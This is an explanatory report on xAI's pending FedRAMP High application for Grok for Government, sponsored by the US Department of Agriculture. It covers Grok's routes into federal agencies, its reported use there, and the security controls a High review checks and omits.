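# xAI's bid for FedRAMP High authorization of Grok, sponsored by the US Department of Agriculture

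## What did xAI and the Agriculture Department set out to do?

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes the chatbot Grok. In April 2026 two news outlets reported that the company was seeking FedRAMP High authorization for the version of Grok that it sells to public agencies, and that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) was sponsoring the application. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, runs a common security review for the cloud services that US agencies use. High is its strictest level, meant for unclassified data whose loss or exposure could do severe harm. A sponsor is the agency that reviews the service first, for its own use. Sponsorship therefore starts a review and does not approve the product. In late November 2026, more than seven months after the reports, FedRAMP's records still showed the application in process.

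### The company, the product and the agencies

By the time of the application, xAI belonged to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. SpaceX announced the acquisition on 2 February 2026, and *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI* (Tamsut, 2026) cited a Bloomberg figure of $1.25 trillion for the merged business. Musk was already chief executive of both companies (Gerut, *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, 2026), so he remained in control.

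In May 2026 Reuters still called SpaceX's AI subsidiary xAI, but by the end of August the press was calling it SpaceXAI. On 4 October Musk agreed, in reply to a user on X, to rename it again, to SpaceXSI. President Trump had been urging people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) gave no date for the change because Musk had not offered one.

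The Pentagon used yet another name, "Starshield AI's Grok for Government", when it announced that the chatbot was on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. Starshield is SpaceX's brand for military and intelligence customers. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon launches Musk's Grok for military use* (2026) dates the launch to 31 August and says that the Pentagon had signed its contract with Starshield AI more than a year before. The Pentagon contract that xAI announced in July 2025 fits that description, so Starshield AI looks like the same business under a new name. FedRAMP's public list gave the company's name as xAI in May 2026.

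xAI introduced Grok for Government in July 2025, presenting it as a suite of products that would bring its most advanced models to government customers. Engadget's *xAI starts offering Grok to US government agencies* reports that the suite included the commercial Grok 4 model and the Deep Search tool, with adjustments for federal, state and local agencies, and that xAI promised custom models for national security work. The government version is separate from the chatbot that anyone can use on X, but xAI built it from its commercial products. A security review of the government version does not settle questions about how the public chatbot behaves, though a fault in a shared model could appear in both.

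Some press reports and the sales page of Carahsoft, a reseller that handles much of the federal government's software purchasing, call the product "Grok Enterprise for Government". It appears to be the same product as Grok for Government. Carahsoft's *Procure xAI Grok Enterprise through GSA OneGov* describes a chatbot that can search live data, work with text, code and images, and limit what each user sees by role.

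USDA is a less obvious partner for an AI company than the Pentagon. It supports farmers and ranchers, inspects meat, manages the national forests and pays for food assistance, so it holds financial and personal records on millions of households. USDA's *AI Strategy* (2025) argues for new technology as a way to serve farmers, and mentions disaster relief and animal disease outbreaks as work where speed matters.

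The last party is the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing office, which houses FedRAMP and speaks for it publicly. In August 2025, GSA (2025) reported that FedRAMP had newly authorized 124 services so far that fiscal year and said that AI products would get priority in its reviews. A month later, GSA struck a purchasing deal with xAI that opened Grok to every federal agency. According to GSA (2025), the deal gave agencies "an upgrade path" to a FedRAMP-approved version. The April 2026 application was therefore no surprise, since FedRAMP had been on xAI's agenda for seven months. After the deal, xAI still needed an agency willing to sponsor it.

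### What FedRAMP approves, and what an agency approves

A cloud service is software that runs on the provider's computers and reaches the user over the internet. If a USDA employee pastes a farmer's loan application into a cloud-based chatbot and asks for a summary, the text leaves the department's network and travels to servers controlled by the company or a data center it rents from. The department cannot physically secure those servers itself or decide who has access to them, but federal law makes agencies responsible for the security of their information even when a contractor handles it.

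For that reason, an agency official has to sign an authorization to operate (ATO) before a system goes into use, accepting the risk of running it. An ATO covers only that agency's use. FedRAMP's *Department of Agriculture* page lists 15 of these authorizations by USDA for cloud products, including mapping software from Esri and backup software from Cohesity.

FedRAMP exists to keep agencies from each investigating the same service from scratch and asking the same company the same questions dozens of times. The provider goes through one review against a common set of requirements, and other agencies can then use the resulting file in making their own decisions. Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"*, describe it as a program created to protect the government against cyber threats, though their investigation is about how it approved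 a large Microsoft product that FedRAMP's own reviewers could not vouch for.

The FedRAMP Marketplace, the program's public catalogue, shows the effect of sharing. It had 648 entries in May 2026. The file-sharing company Box had 51 authorizations for a single product, while the entry for "xAI, Grok for Government" had none.

That figure counts letters from agencies, which are easy to confuse with FedRAMP's own approval because for years FedRAMP called that an "authorization" too. Under the law, as FedRAMP explains in its guide to the terms, a FedRAMP authorization certifies that a cloud product "has completed a FedRAMP authorization process". This means that someone has examined the service and that agencies can read the evidence. Each agency, including the Treasury, for example, must still decide whether the service suits its own data and purposes before using it. Dan Chandler, a security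 engineer at FedRAMP, made the same point at an industry event in May 2026, when he called the program's approval "not a blanket approval" for use across the government, according to Secureframe.

xAI is taking what FedRAMP calls the traditional path, which requires "an initial review by a federal agency sponsor". The sponsor, here USDA, reviews the service as a prospective customer. If it is satisfied, it signs an ATO, and FedRAMP's rules for agencies require it to send the program a copy of the letter (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP bases its own decision partly on that review. USDA can still decline to sign after examining the evidence, so its agreement to sponsor Grok does not guarantee even its own approval.

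Under the scheme in force in April 2026, FedRAMP sorted services into Low, Moderate and High according to the damage that a loss of their data would cause. A company has little need of High if it only wants to help officials draft press releases, but it does need High if it wants its chatbot used in emergency services or with law enforcement files or large sets of health and financial records. xAI's choice of High suggests that it hopes to win this more sensitive work. None of the levels covers classified information, which has separate rules.

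### New words for the same approval

FedRAMP changed its vocabulary while xAI's application was under way. Early in 2026 it proposed new labels with the stated aim of ending the confusion between its authorization and an agency's ATO. It first planned to replace Low, Moderate and High with numbers, but later settled on letters. According to FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026), a preview of the new rules published on 4 May made "FedRAMP Certification" the single official name for the program's approval and introduced Classes A to D. The full rules followed in late June, and FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) makes them mandatory for everyone from 1 January 2027.

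FedRAMP High became Class D. *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, matches Class B to the old Low and Class C to Moderate, and describes Class A as a new entry stage for companies that plan to move to a higher class. Secureframe, which sells compliance software, incorrectly matches Low, Moderate and High to A, B and C, which would put Class D above the old High.

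Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls* reports that FedRAMP has warned agencies not to treat the classes as exact replacements for the older levels, because a class describes how much evidence a provider supplies and how often, not how secure the service is. The rough equivalence is enough for following xAI's case, and the Marketplace itself uses the label "Class D (High)". The April news reports came out three weeks before the switch and use the older terms.

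### The reports of April 2026

The earliest dated evidence of the application is a FedRAMP Marketplace record that appears to be Grok's. It dates the status "Agency Auth In Process", meaning that an agency's review is under way, to 10 April 2026. The record lists the service on the sponsor-based path at Class D (High), with zero authorizations.

The following Monday, 13 April, the business magazine Fast Company published an exclusive, *Agriculture Department plans to use Grok, despite growing concerns over the chatbot* (2026), which included a statement from USDA. The department said it was "proud" to go ahead with a new plan to use Grok for a range of applications and to sponsor the chatbot for federal approval. The magazine called this a major win for xAI, since many officials had stayed wary of Grok after its antisemitic posts in 2025 even as they adopted rival models.

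FedScoop, a trade publication that covers government technology, reported the story the same day in *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization*, crediting Fast Company with the news and confirming the sponsorship through one unnamed source. According to the article, authorization would require more than 400 security controls (individual safeguards a system must have), an outside assessment and a review of the documents. One accounting firm estimated that the process could take a couple of years.

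The Agriculture Department has publicly confirmed more than once that it is backing Grok, including in May, when it told Reuters that it was "proud to sponsor Grok". The claim therefore doesn't depend on a single unnamed source, and the sponsorship is well established even though no one has signed an authorization to operate (ATO).

USDA's plans for Grok are much less clear. FedScoop called the department the "latest known user" of the chatbot, while Fast Company wrote only of a plan to use it, which the evidence supports better. Five weeks later, Reuters' *Exclusive-Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) quoted three unnamed information-technology professionals at USDA who were not aware of anyone using Grok there. USDA has tens of thousands of employees, so these three could easily have missed a small trial. Reuters also asked the department how often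 staff used the chatbot, but it did not answer that question.

xAI's aims have to be read mostly from its conduct. The company did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions about Grok in government. FedScoop presented the application as part of an effort to spread Grok across federal agencies, and Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies the government's use of AI at the Brookings Institution, told the outlet that the goal was unsurprising "given the myriad of contracts that are in play".

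xAI also had a commercial reason to want the approval. Its owner, SpaceX, was preparing to sell shares to the public that spring, and had told regulators that it expected to earn far more from building AI for companies and other large organizations than from any of its other businesses. It valued that market at $26.5 trillion. Reuters described FedRAMP High as "a kind of seal of approval for sensitive government work", and such a seal is also useful when selling to banks or hospitals. It is unclear how much the planned share sale influenced the timing, since the purchasing deal of September 2025 had already pointed xAI towards FedRAMP months before SpaceX bought the company.

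## How did Grok reach federal agencies without FedRAMP authorization, and how much is it used?

Grok reached the federal government about a year before USDA agreed to sponsor its FedRAMP authorization, according to press reports. Elon Musk's cost-cutting team brought it in first, a Pentagon contract followed in July 2025, and a purchasing deal that September made it available to every agency. None of these steps depended on FedRAMP's approval. But civilian agencies have reported very few uses of the chatbot. Its largest group of potential users is at the Pentagon, which runs its own security reviews and made Grok available to staff in August 2026.

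### Musk's team in government

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Musk led in the first months of President Trump's second term, was a team of software engineers and others with the stated aim of cutting waste. In *Musk’s DOGE expanding his Grok AI in U.S. government, raising conflict concerns* (23 May 2025), Reuters cited three unnamed people who said the team was increasingly using Grok to analyze government data. One of them described a customized version of the chatbot that staff used to answer questions, prepare reports and analyze data.

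The reporters could not find out what data the team had entered or how it had set up the system. Five specialists in technology and government ethics said the arrangement could break security and privacy laws if the data was sensitive or confidential. Their worry was reasonable because DOGE had by then gained access to databases holding personal information on millions of Americans, but nobody showed that such records had reached Grok.

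The other two people said that DOGE staff had spent two months telling officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to use Grok, although DHS had not approved it. A DHS spokesperson denied this: "DOGE hasn't pushed any employees to use any particular tools or products." The statement did not address whether DOGE was using Grok for its own analysis, as the first source had claimed. The spokesperson did not answer further questions, and the reporters could not establish whether DHS staff had done as DOGE asked.

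In another case, described in the Office of Rep. Beyer's *Congressional letter to administration on DOGE use of AI*, a DOGE staffer who also worked at SpaceX reportedly built an assistant for colleagues on Grok-2, an earlier xAI model, and hosted it on a personal website. If so, a tool for government work ran on a private site, where an agency's security staff would normally have no control over it.

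### The Pentagon contract and the purchasing schedule

The DOGE story drew a response from Congress the following week, when Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, urged the Pentagon to keep its AI contracting competitive, according to Reuters' *US senator calls for AI competition in Pentagon contracting*. On 14 July 2025 xAI announced Grok for Government and a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, as Mathews reported in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (2025). The figure is a ceiling and does not show how much the Pentagon has spent. OpenAI got a contract of the same size, and the Pentagon also made awards to Google and Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026).

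xAI announced on the same day that it had joined GSA's schedule. This is a catalogue of contracts with terms that GSA has already negotiated, which saves an agency from starting a purchase from nothing. A place on it makes a product easier to buy and says nothing about whether the product is secure enough for a particular agency's data.

The listing was gone within weeks. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* reported in August that Carahsoft, xAI's reseller, had dropped Grok from its federal offerings and kept only a version for state and local governments. GSA had also launched USAi, a government-wide AI platform, without Grok. The two sides had been close to a deal. GSA employees had met xAI representatives on 4 June, and a service agreement on Carahsoft's site was marked "GSA Approved 6.26.25". Wired's sources blamed the collapse on Grok's antisemitic posts in July.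 GSA said only that it was still evaluating models and that a model's absence should not be taken as a final decision.

The listing came back at the end of August, and this time there is written evidence of why. Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* quotes an email, obtained and published by Wired, in which Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, told staff, "Grok/xAI needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH". He asked for all the previously listed products to be included and for someone to contact Carahsoft immediately. By that Friday, agencies could buy Grok 3 and Grok 4 on GSA's online marketplace.

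The email is good evidence that GSA's leadership believed it was acting on the White House's wishes, but it does not identify who gave the instruction or explain why. Trump and Musk had quarreled in public that summer, so a favor to a close ally is not an obvious explanation. The order concerned a purchasing list, although Engadget's headline referred to approval. Bloomberg Government's headline from the following month, *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies*, could be misunderstood in the same way.

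### Forty-two cents per agency

That second headline referred to the OneGov agreement of September 2025. Through OneGov, GSA negotiates one price with a software company for the whole government. GSA announced that under the xAI deal, each agency could have Grok 4 and a faster variant for 42 cents. The offer runs for 18 months, until March 2027, and includes training and help from xAI engineers. A month earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had each set their price at $1.

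The 42-cent price covers an entire agency. Carahsoft's *Grok Enterprise Offer to US Federal Government Purchase* lists unlimited seats and an ordinary price of $360 per license per year. At that rate, an agency with 1,000 users would pay $540,000 over the 18 months. Like its rivals, xAI was in effect giving the product away. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) describes such pricing as a common way to get agencies used to a tool before moving them to more expensive contracts.

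Carahsoft's guide lists SOC 2 Type 2 as the main security credential. This is an audit in which an outside firm checks over several months whether a company's safeguards work, and private companies often ask their suppliers for one. It does not replace a FedRAMP review, and the guide does not mention FedRAMP.

GSA's announcement described an "upgrade path" to separate enterprise subscriptions that had more features and higher usage limits and were "aligned" with FedRAMP and the Pentagon's own security levels. The cheap offer was therefore not the FedRAMP version, and even the enterprise subscriptions were only "aligned" with the program's requirements, which is weaker than having its approval. GSA announced no date by which xAI had to finish the process. If the application is still open in March 2027, the promotional price will expire before any agency can buy a FedRAMP-approved Grok.

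### The conflict-of-interest objection

While leading DOGE, Musk was a special government employee, a category for people who serve the government for no more than 130 days. A criminal statute forbids these employees, like other officials, to take part in government matters that could benefit them financially. Richard Painter, ethics counsel to President George W. Bush, said in the story that Pakistan Today reprinted that Musk could have violated the statute if he had a direct part in decisions to use Grok. Painter said the statute would not cover Musk's staff if they promoted Grok without him, perhaps to please him, but he thought this would still give "the appearance of self-dealing".

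A second concern, about competition, would apply whether or not Musk had given an order. Experts told the reporters that government data could help xAI train its models, or show Musk nonpublic information about contracts at agencies where his companies do business. Cary Coglianese, a specialist in federal regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, said that DOGE's access could give xAI an edge over other contractors.

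Musk, the White House and xAI did not respond to the reporters. DHS issued its denial, and the Pentagon said nobody had "directed" its DOGE team to use any AI tool, including Grok. In August, GSA said it was treating all AI companies equally.

No public evidence shows that Musk personally took part in a decision to use Grok, so the criminal charge remains hypothetical. He also left his government post at the end of May 2025, before the Pentagon contract and the OneGov deal, and competitors received similar terms. The claim of equal treatment is harder to accept, because within weeks GSA staff were told by email to restore xAI's products quickly, at the White House's request. The order only restored a listing that xAI had already had, but FedScoop had by then reported that GSA was still evaluating the models.

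### Using a service that FedRAMP has not approved

A contract lets an agency buy Grok, but the agency still needs an authorization to operate (ATO) before employees can use it for government work. The agency's own official can sign the ATO before FedRAMP reaches a decision, as a sponsoring agency's official does.

Under government policy, agencies should use FedRAMP for their cloud services, but an agency does not break the law merely by trying a service that lacks FedRAMP authorization. In that case, the agency has to gather and judge the security evidence itself.

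A pilot limits risk by restricting who uses the service and what they can enter. The *Treasury Compliance Plan* says that the Treasury Department governs generative AI through a "certified FISMA-moderate pilot environment", with user agreements and oversight. FISMA is the federal information security law, and "moderate" is one level below high. The plan covers generative AI in general, so it does not prove that Treasury's trial of Grok uses that environment.

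Like Grok, ChatGPT reached federal employees before OpenAI announced FedRAMP authorization for it. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, gave its employees ChatGPT in September 2025, according to Government Executive's *OPM adds OpenAI to its employees’ computers* (2025). OpenAI (2026) announced FedRAMP authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise seven months later, on 27 April 2026.

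In the meantime, an agency mostly gives up using Grok for sensitive work. A 2024 DHS policy let staff use certain commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, for non-sensitive and non-confidential data, but required them to use an internal DHS chatbot for more sensitive material. Under a similar rule, an employee could ask Grok to shorten a press release or summarize a published regulation, but could not paste in an asylum file or, at USDA, a farmer's loan application.

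In May 2025 DHS abruptly cut off all commercial AI tools after it suspected that workers had used them improperly with sensitive data, according to two of the sources in the Pakistan Today reprint. Employees will sometimes enter things they shouldn't, which is one reason for agencies to want FedRAMP approval at a suitable level even for an ordinary office chatbot.

### The uses agencies have reported

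The AI use inventories that federal agencies publish each year are the best public source on Grok's use in civilian government, and they show a handful of small projects. FedScoop's *OPM drops Claude, adds Grok and Codex to AI use disclosure* listed several of these projects in early 2026, and Reuters later found another at the Election Assistance Commission, a small agency that helps states run elections.

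| Agency | Reported use of Grok or xAI's products | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (Energy Department) | General questions, research, writing and summarizing documents | Pilot | FedScoop |
| Department of Health and Human Services | First drafts of documents; scheduling and managing social media posts | Listed among off-the-shelf products | FedScoop |
| Treasury Department | Tried by software engineers in place of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | Testing | FedScoop |
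| Office of Personnel Management | Low-level tasks, rated "low-impact" by the agency | In production since early 2026 | FedScoop, Reuters |
| Election Assistance Commission | Limited test or pilot; evaluation "ongoing" in May 2026 | Pilot | Reuters |

Most of this is office work that need not involve sensitive records, which is consistent with Grok's lack of FedRAMP approval. OPM's use is harder to explain because "in production" means regular use rather than a trial, yet FedRAMP still counted no agency authorizations for Grok in November 2026. OPM may have approved a different version from the one under review, covered Grok in the ATO of a larger system, or simply not sent FedRAMP a letter, but the public records don't show which.

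In late February 2026, Trump banned Anthropic from government work after the company and the Pentagon disputed limits on the use of its models, and agencies began removing Claude. Treasury's engineers were testing Grok partly to replace it. OPM added Grok in the same update that removed Claude, but its spokeswoman, McLaurine Pinover, told FedScoop that the two changes were unrelated and that work on Grok had already begun.

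### Reuters' count

In May 2026, Reuters reviewed the combined inventory for 2025, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget had compiled from the agencies' records. Of the more than 400 entries that named a specific vendor, only three, or less than 1 percent, involved xAI or Grok. OpenAI's models were used in 234, Gemini or other Alphabet products in 33, and Claude in 26.

The OpenAI figure includes Microsoft Copilot, which uses OpenAI's models and comes from a company whose software most offices already have, so it does not show how many agencies chose ChatGPT over Grok. Claude is the fairer comparison because Anthropic, like xAI, was a newer supplier that had reached a deal with GSA in late summer 2025. Claude still had almost nine times as many entries as Grok.

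A separate part of the inventory covers more ambitious applications with fewer users. Reuters found three references to Grok there too, all describing limited tests at Livermore or the Election Assistance Commission, compared with 140 uses of OpenAI and Microsoft products. The story also mentions Grok at OPM and at Health and Human Services, and these uses are hard to reconcile with a total of three. The true number may be six or seven, which would still be small by comparison.

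Other gaps in the data could matter more. Many agencies left the vendor's name blank, and agencies defined "use case" differently. A single entry can represent a tool that ten people tried or one that ten thousand use every day. The inventories leave out the Pentagon and most national security work. Grok's OneGov deal was also in effect for only about three months of the year they cover. Wirtschafter, the Brookings researcher, warned Reuters about the differing definitions but called the database the most comprehensive available outside the military and intelligence agencies. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* finds that the scale and pace of AI use vary greatly among agencies.

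Interviews are consistent with the numbers. Wirtschafter told Lindsey Wilkinson of FedScoop in April 2026 that ChatGPT and Claude were "way more prominent" among the government technologists she spoke to. Many used chatbots tailored to their agency, such as the State Department's StateChat, and those did not run on Grok. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that xAI had lost a bid that month to build a product for the Department of Veterans Affairs because Grok did not meet the department's requirements.

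The reason so few agencies adopted a nearly free product is less certain. Vineet Jain, who runs the business software company Egnyte, told Reuters that the low numbers suggest Grok lacks the security rigor that federal work demands. But the numbers alone can't establish that, since agencies may have been content with the tools they already had or put off by Grok's public scandals. One Pentagon source gave a simpler reason, that Grok is "just not the best model out there". FedRAMP approval would remove only the security obstacle.

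### Grok on the Pentagon's platform

The Pentagon made Grok available to its staff on 31 August 2026, seven months later than planned. It had signed an agreement in December 2025 to add xAI's models to GenAI.mil, as announced in the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Grok would go live "later this month", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

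The Department of War suggested uses such as market research for purchasing staff and supply chain management. It also said that 1.7 million people, out of a workforce of more than 3 million, had used GenAI.mil. Those people had joined the platform before Grok arrived, many of them to use Google's Gemini, so the figure measures Grok's potential audience rather than its use. Jamison (2026), in *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, reports that ChatGPT Mil, a military version of OpenAI's chatbot, launched on the same day as Grok with the same security accreditation.

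That accreditation is Impact Level 5, which allows staff to use Grok with controlled unclassified information. This information is not secret, but the government must still protect it. Examples include personnel files and technical data on weapons. The Pentagon grades cloud services by the sensitivity of the information they hold. Level 2 covers public and other low-risk information, and Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information. Level 5 covers controlled information that needs stronger protection, as well as unclassified national security systems. Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret.

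Level 5 and FedRAMP High use the same federal catalogue of security controls. The Pentagon bases its requirements on FedRAMP's and adds military conditions, such as keeping its data apart from that of customers outside the government. A company that has passed at Level 5 has probably done much of the work required for High, and can reuse some of the evidence.

Pentagon approval does not bring FedRAMP authorization, or the reverse, because different officials make the two decisions for different users. The Pentagon can accept risk for the military's data and networks but not for USDA's, and it cannot certify a product on FedRAMP's behalf. The two reviews may also cover different installations, since a chatbot inside GenAI.mil can run on different servers, with different connections and administrators, from one sold to a civilian department. A service with FedRAMP High would still have to meet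 the Pentagon's extra conditions. Nearly three months after the GenAI.mil launch, FedRAMP still listed Grok's civilian application as in process.

xAI has also moved into classified work, which FedRAMP does not cover. In May 2026 it became one of seven companies to deploy on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Reuters.

### America.gov

The most public use of Grok in government began on 29 September 2026, when the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot meant to be a single entrance to federal services. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that GSA runs the site and that it draws its answers from about 29,000 government websites. Joe Gebbia, the government's chief design officer, told CNBC that Gemini and Grok power it, and Google confirmed its involvement. It is unclear how the site divides questions between the two models,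 so no particular answer can be attributed to Grok, including the reply on the first day that official sources show no fraud large enough to have changed the 2020 election.

For now, the site only answers questions and links to official pages. This requires little security because the source material is public, though people may type private details into their questions. In 2027, the government plans to let people use the site to apply for services such as Medicare and passports and to track their applications. Trump's executive order forbids creating a central system of records on Americans, but these applications contain health and identity information. If Grok handles any of that information, the site will need a much stronger security approval than a chatbot that searches public web pages.

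## What does a FedRAMP High review check, and what does it leave out?

A FedRAMP High review checks whether a cloud service protects government data and keeps running when something goes wrong. It covers about 400 safeguards, from encryption and login cards to backup sites and the screening of programmers. It does not test whether a chatbot's answers are accurate, unbiased or safe, so Grok could pass and still give a USDA employee a wrong answer.

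### How the data sets the level

The government decides how strongly to protect information by estimating the harm if that protection failed. The definitions come from *FIPS 199*, a 2004 federal security standard written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An agency rates each kind of information for confidentiality (keeping it from people who should not see it), integrity (preventing improper changes or destruction), and availability (being able to reach it in time).

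Each rating is low, moderate or high. Moderate means serious harm, such as a significant financial loss or a non-life-threatening injury. High means severe or catastrophic harm, which can include loss of life or financial ruin, according to FedRAMP's *Important Considerations*.

The highest of the three ratings sets the level. A service is High if losing access to its data could lead to deaths, even if a leak of that data would do little harm. USDA's *Information Technology Security Baselines and Security Control Tailoring* (2023) applies the same principle to a system that holds several kinds of information, so one very sensitive kind raises the level for everything stored with it.

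*Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories* (Stine, Kissel and colleagues, 2008) suggests starting ratings for common kinds of government information. The table uses them to rate an example chatbot that handles both farm loans and animal-disease alerts. It does not show USDA's rating of Grok.

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
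|---|---|---|---|
| Farm loan file, treated as "direct loans" | Low | Low | Low |
| The same file, allowing for personal details | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Animal-disease alert, treated as "emergency response" | Low | High | High |
| Chatbot that handles both | Moderate | High | High |

The starting rating for loans looks lenient for files that may hold a farmer's Social Security number and a list of debts, but Stine and colleagues note that personal information covered by the Privacy Act often deserves a moderate rating for confidentiality. They also warn that a large collection of records can be more sensitive than any single record in it.

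A disease alert needs little secrecy because USDA wants farmers to read it. But if an intruder removed infected farms from the list, or inspectors could not open the alert for a day, a disease could spread before anyone stopped the movement of livestock. The alert therefore gets high ratings for integrity and availability in the illustration, which makes the chatbot High overall.

Much of USDA's ordinary work would not need High authorization. Stine and colleagues initially rate food assistance, subsidies and loans as low for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and personal details would usually raise them only to moderate. Nearly 80 percent of the services FedRAMP approves are at Moderate. The stronger case for High at USDA comes from emergencies. For example, information about public land normally rates low, but firefighters' lives can depend on it in fire season.

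The customer agency makes the final decision on the impact level, because agencies differ in their missions and in how much risk they accept. xAI can build Grok for Government to the High standard, but USDA still has to decide which of its data the system should handle.

### The controls at each level

Once the level is set, the provider has to meet a list of security controls that FedRAMP takes from SP 800-53, a NIST catalogue. xAI's route is called "Rev5" after the catalogue's fifth revision. The rules FedRAMP (2026) published in June list 155 controls for Class B (Low), 322 for Class C (Moderate) and 409 for Class D (High).

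FedRAMP's *Rev. 5 Transition Overview* (2023) listed 156 controls at Low, 323 at Moderate and 410 at High, one more at each level than the current count. The control since removed appears to be CA-05, which requires a plan for fixing known weaknesses. FedScoop's figure of "more than 400" for xAI is correct under either count.

The totals include what NIST calls enhancements, which add a requirement to a basic control and carry a number in parentheses. For example, IA-02 requires users to identify themselves, and IA-02(12) requires the service to accept government ID cards. The totals are a poor measure of effort, because a control that requires a written policy counts the same as one that requires a second data center. Eighteen of the 409 controls call for policies and procedures, one for each family of controls.

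| Family | What it covers | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Who can reach which data and functions | 43 | 50 |
| Awareness and training | Security training for staff | 6 | 6 |
| Audit and accountability | Logs of what users and systems do | 16 | 27 |
| Assessment, authorization and monitoring | Independent tests and continuing checks | 13 | 15 |
| Configuration management | Approved settings and control of changes | 27 | 34 |
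| Contingency planning | Backups, second sites and recovery | 23 | 35 |
| Identification and authentication | Proof of identity at login | 27 | 30 |
| Incident response | Handling and reporting of breaches | 17 | 24 |
| Maintenance | Repairs, tools and repair staff | 10 | 12 |
| Media protection | Handling and wiping of disks | 7 | 10 |
| Physical and environmental protection | Doors, guards, power and fire | 19 | 26 |
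| Planning | Security plans and rules for users | 7 | 7 |
| Personnel security | Screening and departure of staff | 10 | 11 |
| Risk assessment | Scans for weaknesses and analysis of threats | 11 | 13 |
| System and services acquisition | How the provider builds software and uses suppliers | 21 | 25 |
| System and communications protection | Network boundaries and encryption | 29 | 35 |
| System and information integrity | Software flaws, malware and monitoring | 24 | 35 |
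| Supply chain risk management | Tampered or counterfeit components | 12 | 14 |
| **Total** | | **322** | **409** |

Class D adds 87 controls to Class C. Contingency planning gains 12, logging and system integrity gain 11 each, and training and planning gain none. Much of the extra work therefore goes into detecting attacks quickly and recovering from them.

Some of the additions would matter a good deal for a chatbot. Class C already requires the provider to analyze network traffic for signs that someone is secretly taking data out. Class D adds SC-07(10), which also requires the provider to prevent such theft, known as exfiltration. A chatbot that can search the web or connect to other software has more ways to send data out than one that only answers from its training, so xAI would have to control each of those connections.

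SC-03 requires the provider to isolate security functions from the rest of the system. In a chatbot, the software that controls which files an employee may open should run separately from the model, so that a cleverly worded prompt cannot cause the model to change someone's permissions.

SA-21 requires screening for developers. Class C already covers staff screening in general, but SA-21 applies to the people who build the system and could plant a weakness in it before it reaches a customer.

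SI-07(15) requires the provider to confirm that software is genuine before installing it, usually by checking a digital signature. SR-09 requires protection against tampering and ways to detect it. An AI model's behavior depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, which are closer to data than to code. An attacker who replaced Grok's weights could change how it behaves without touching the surrounding software, so xAI and its assessor would need to make sure that these checks cover the weights too.

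### What the controls mean for a chatbot

A USDA loan officer who wants Grok to summarize a farmer's file must first log in. IA-02(12) requires the service to accept the ID card that federal employees carry, so that a stolen password alone would not let someone in. This control applies even at Class B.

The file then travels to the provider's servers. SC-08(01) requires encryption in transit, and SC-28(01) requires it in storage. FedRAMP lists encryption modules without government validation among the typical barriers to approval. Encryption does little to protect the file while Grok is processing it, because the model normally needs readable text. The farmer's privacy then depends on other controls. SC-39 requires the system to keep programs on the same machine apart, and SC-04 requires it to stop data left in shared memory from reaching another user.

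SA-09(05) restricts where the provider stores and processes information. For a chatbot, this has to cover the machines that run the model and the database that stores old conversations. If xAI stored the officer's chats at an approved site but sent each question to an unapproved one for an answer, it would not meet the requirement.

The service also has to keep logs, which could help USDA find out who uploaded the file and when if it later turned up in the wrong hands. Class D adds a "non-repudiation" control, which requires evidence strong enough that a user cannot plausibly deny an action. A chatbot's logs can also be sensitive if they contain the text of prompts. Class D requires the provider to keep logs on separate machines and use cryptography to protect them from tampering.

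The officer might also paste in information that Grok isn't approved to hold. FedRAMP calls this a spill, and from Class C upward the provider needs a plan to handle one. This control should limit the damage, but it won't stop people from making the mistake. DHS suspected people were doing so when it cut off commercial chatbots in 2025.

CP-07 requires an alternate processing site in case the data center fails. Class D also requires the provider to keep that site ready for use and to test its recovery plan there. A second site for Grok could be expensive to keep ready because a large language model needs many specialized chips, while office software can run on ordinary servers.

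Finally, CA-08 requires penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. From Class C upward, the testers must be independent and the provider must hold "red team" exercises. In the NIST catalogue, that phrase means a simulated attack on an organization's systems, though AI companies often use it for attempts to coax a model into giving harmful answers. Testers might well try to make Grok reveal another user's files, but they could meet the requirement without asking it about politics or medicine.

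### The boundary, and where Grok runs

The review covers only the equipment, software and connections inside the assessment boundary. If the provider draws that boundary too tightly, the review can miss a part of the service that handles government data. FedRAMP lists an inaccurate boundary among the typical barriers to approval, along with outside services that hold or carry federal data without a high enough approval of their own.

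Live search could be a difficult case for Grok, because part of an employee's question may leave the boundary when the chatbot turns it into a web search. FedRAMP's 2023 templates require a provider to describe any outside service that lacks FedRAMP authorization, including what data flows to it and what would happen if an attacker compromised it. xAI might have to bring its search service inside the boundary, limit what Grok can send to it, or turn live search off for government users.

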